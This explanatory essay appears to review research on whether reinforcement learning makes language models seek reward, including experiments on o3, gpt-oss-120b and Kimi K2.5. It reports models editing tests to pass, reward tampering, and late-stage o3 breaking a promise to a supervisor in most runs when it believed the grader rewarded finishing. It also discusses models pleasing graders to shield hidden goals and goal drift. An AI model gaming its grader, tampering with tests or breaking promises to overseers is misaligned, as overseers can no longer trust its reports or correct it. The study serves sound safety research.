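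The first version of the method changed one belief at a time, and it failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew its goal. When they gave it documents saying that EU law favoured list comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's preferred style could be doing so because it assumes users want that style too.

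The solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite beliefs. In one copy's world, the grader prefers feature f and the users prefer its opposite. In the other copy's world, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader wants it − rate of f when the users want it

A small model of the choice shows why this works. Convert each rate p into log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], and suppose the model's ordinary taste for f has log-odds b, the grader has a pull of g and users have a pull of u. The two copies then have log-odds of

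b + g − u and b − g + u

and the difference is 2 × (g − u). The model's ordinary taste has dropped out, leaving only the contest between the grader and the users.

It also shows why Højmark and colleagues mostly report gaps in log-odds. Suppose g − u = 0.5. If b = 1, the two copies use f 82% and 62% of the time. If b = 4, they use it 98.9% and 97.1% of the time. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 1.8, although the grader's advantage is the same and the log-odds gap is 1 in both cases.

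To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right target for all three, and the grader-pleaser favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On the three other sets of tasks, the user-pleaser leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means that the size of a gap is less reliable than a change in it.

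### What happened to o3

The main experiment used four stages of a single o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested three harmless choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up EU law, which they included because a coding model has little reason to care about it. To cover three styles, six pairs and two directions, they retrained 36 copies of the model at each stage, and each copy went through 14 sets of coding tasks.

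The grader's advantage over users, leadership and EU law grew from the early stages to the late ones. For each of the three, the researchers put the probability that the average gap had increased at 1.000, to three decimal places. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that o3 had just become more obedient to whoever the documents mentioned. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

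The small gaps between the other authorities are a little odd, because if users' or developers' wishes had strongly influenced the model, they should have easily prevailed over an invented regulation. Perhaps only the wishes of whatever was grading o3 had much influence on its use of quotation marks. Or perhaps o3 didn't connect the "OpenAI Leadership" and "LLM Users" in the documents with the people whose wishes it would normally take into account.

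A model could also reasonably follow anyone's preference about quotation marks, so the second experiment tested honesty. Some documents told the model that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and others told it the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete a coding task. The table gives the share of runs, out of about 300 each, in which it broke the promise.

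| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled at the early stage of training and rose by a factor of about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

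The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. Documents saying that the leadership demanded honesty hardly changed the rate as long as the grader wanted the task finished. Documents saying that the grader wanted honesty cut it to 9%, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. So the late model could be honest, but its honesty depended mostly on what the grader wanted.

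The effects are large, and the comparison between stages is the strongest part of the study. A flaw in the documents, such as more convincing writing about the grader, might bias every gap, but it wouldn't explain why the gaps grew. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions were just better at absorbing documents, or had more time to remember them because they reasoned for longer, but neither explained the change.

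I would be more cautious about how to describe it.

In one of the published transcripts, the late model recalls that the grader prefers single quotation marks and doesn't mention that the leadership prefers double ones. It follows the grader without knowingly choosing it over the leadership. In another, the model recalls that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure, works out that the grader would fail an honest answer, and breaks its promise anyway. Both transcripts add to the gap, but only the second shows the model overriding its developers' wishes. Because Højmark and colleagues picked the transcripts by hand, the transcripts don't show how common each kind is.

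The study covers only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The retraining could have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models sometimes failed to use what the documents had taught them, particularly in complicated tasks. The versions without safety training also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Reward hackers and a failed replication

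A model that cheats to get reward should score highly on this measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in that training, ran the comprehension test on both cheating models and on the original models, and averaged the grader's advantage over the three alternatives.

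| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Cheating doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward, since it might skip difficult tests out of habit without considering a grader. A reward-seeker might also behave well because it expects a grader to notice. But the documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than a single trick. The figures also match Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5.

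At least one recent model, the original Kimi K2.5, barely favoured the grader. This is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks, because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and another company's model has little reason to favour either.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' study during an AI safety course. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, so it allows the same comparison as o3. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking, at least in the amount and of the kind that Olmo received. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results. They warn that a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking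 or that the method hasn't worked, and one course project can't rule out the second possibility.

Agents have also shown signs of interest in graders outside these experiments. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that AI agents involved in a break-in during a security test seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

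If o3 became more reward-seeking and Olmo didn't, it would help to know what in their training made the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

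The learning rule from the section on human goals gives a rough idea of why. The push towards a thought or action is its probability times its advantage in reward. Suppose a habit that suits one kind of task comes up 10% of the time on that task, while the thought "what will the grader reward?" comes up once in a thousand times on every kind of task. Let both raise the reward by 0.5 above the average, and divide the training equally among N kinds of task. The average push per training step is

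habit: 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ N = 0.05 ÷ N

thought about the grader: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

With 10 kinds of task, training reinforces the habit ten times as strongly as the thought about the grader. With 100, it reinforces them equally, and with 1,000 it reinforces the thought ten times as strongly as the habit, because every task strengthens the thought. If the thought were ten times rarer at the start, it would take ten times as many kinds of task to reinforce the two equally. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in a more developed toy model. In that model, enough task variety lets reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. When initial likelihood and task variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary of the region where reward-seeking dominates is close to a straight line.

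These calculations assume that what a model learns about one grader carries over to all the others. They also compare reward-seeking only with narrow habits, and leave out its most important competitor, doing what the user is asking for. That strategy also works across tasks, so variety should favour it for the same reason. If the graders are always right, both strategies earn the same reward and training favours neither. But if the graders are wrong on 2% of tasks, and the model can tell how, thinking about the grader earns more on those tasks and the same on the rest. On this argument, variety removes the narrow habits, and the graders' mistakes help determine which general strategy replaces them.

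The usual way to correct a wrong goal is to add training examples where pursuing it fails. For example, moving the coin around during training teaches an agent to stop running to the right. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on reward-seeking, because every new example comes with a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets the full reward. If trainers penalise a reward-seeker for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader checks whether promises are kept.

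### One objective or several

Even a well-run test compares only the explanations that the testers thought of. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader's influence with that of three alternatives, and note that something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could have a stronger influence than any of them. A model that sides with users over the grader also doesn't necessarily have a goal about the world, because it might be pursuing the observation that users look satisfied.

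The test also can't show why a model pleases its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to keep some other goal from being changed until it has more freedom. Models with these two motives behave alike while a grader is watching. They would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect anything they cared about, but testers can't easily create that situation convincingly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting a high reward in the present episode is only one of several related motives that are about equally plausible but carry different risks.

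A small test can miss rare behaviour. If a model tampers with its reward in 0.14% of attempts, as the one in Denison's experiment did, there is about a 66% chance that a test of 300 attempts will include no tampering. Over a million tasks, the same model would tamper about 1,400 times.

An agent may also have no single objective. A gap of 50 points in a test could mean that the model leans towards the grader to the same degree everywhere, or that it follows the grader completely in coding tasks and ignores it in conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. Testers can check whether the log-odds gaps between authorities are consistent. In the simple model of pulls, the grader's advantage over EU law should equal its advantage over users plus the users' advantage over EU law. If the gaps don't add up like this,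 the model has no fixed ranking of the authorities, and even if they do, the ranking may hold only for those tasks.

An objective can also change while the agent is working. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, is about agents that start with a clearly specified goal and gradually depart from it over a long period without human oversight. The changes may be too subtle to notice at any one step. Testers who separate the signal from the state only at the start of a long job would miss a later change, such as an agent that fetches apricots all morning and starts holding up the screen in the afternoon.
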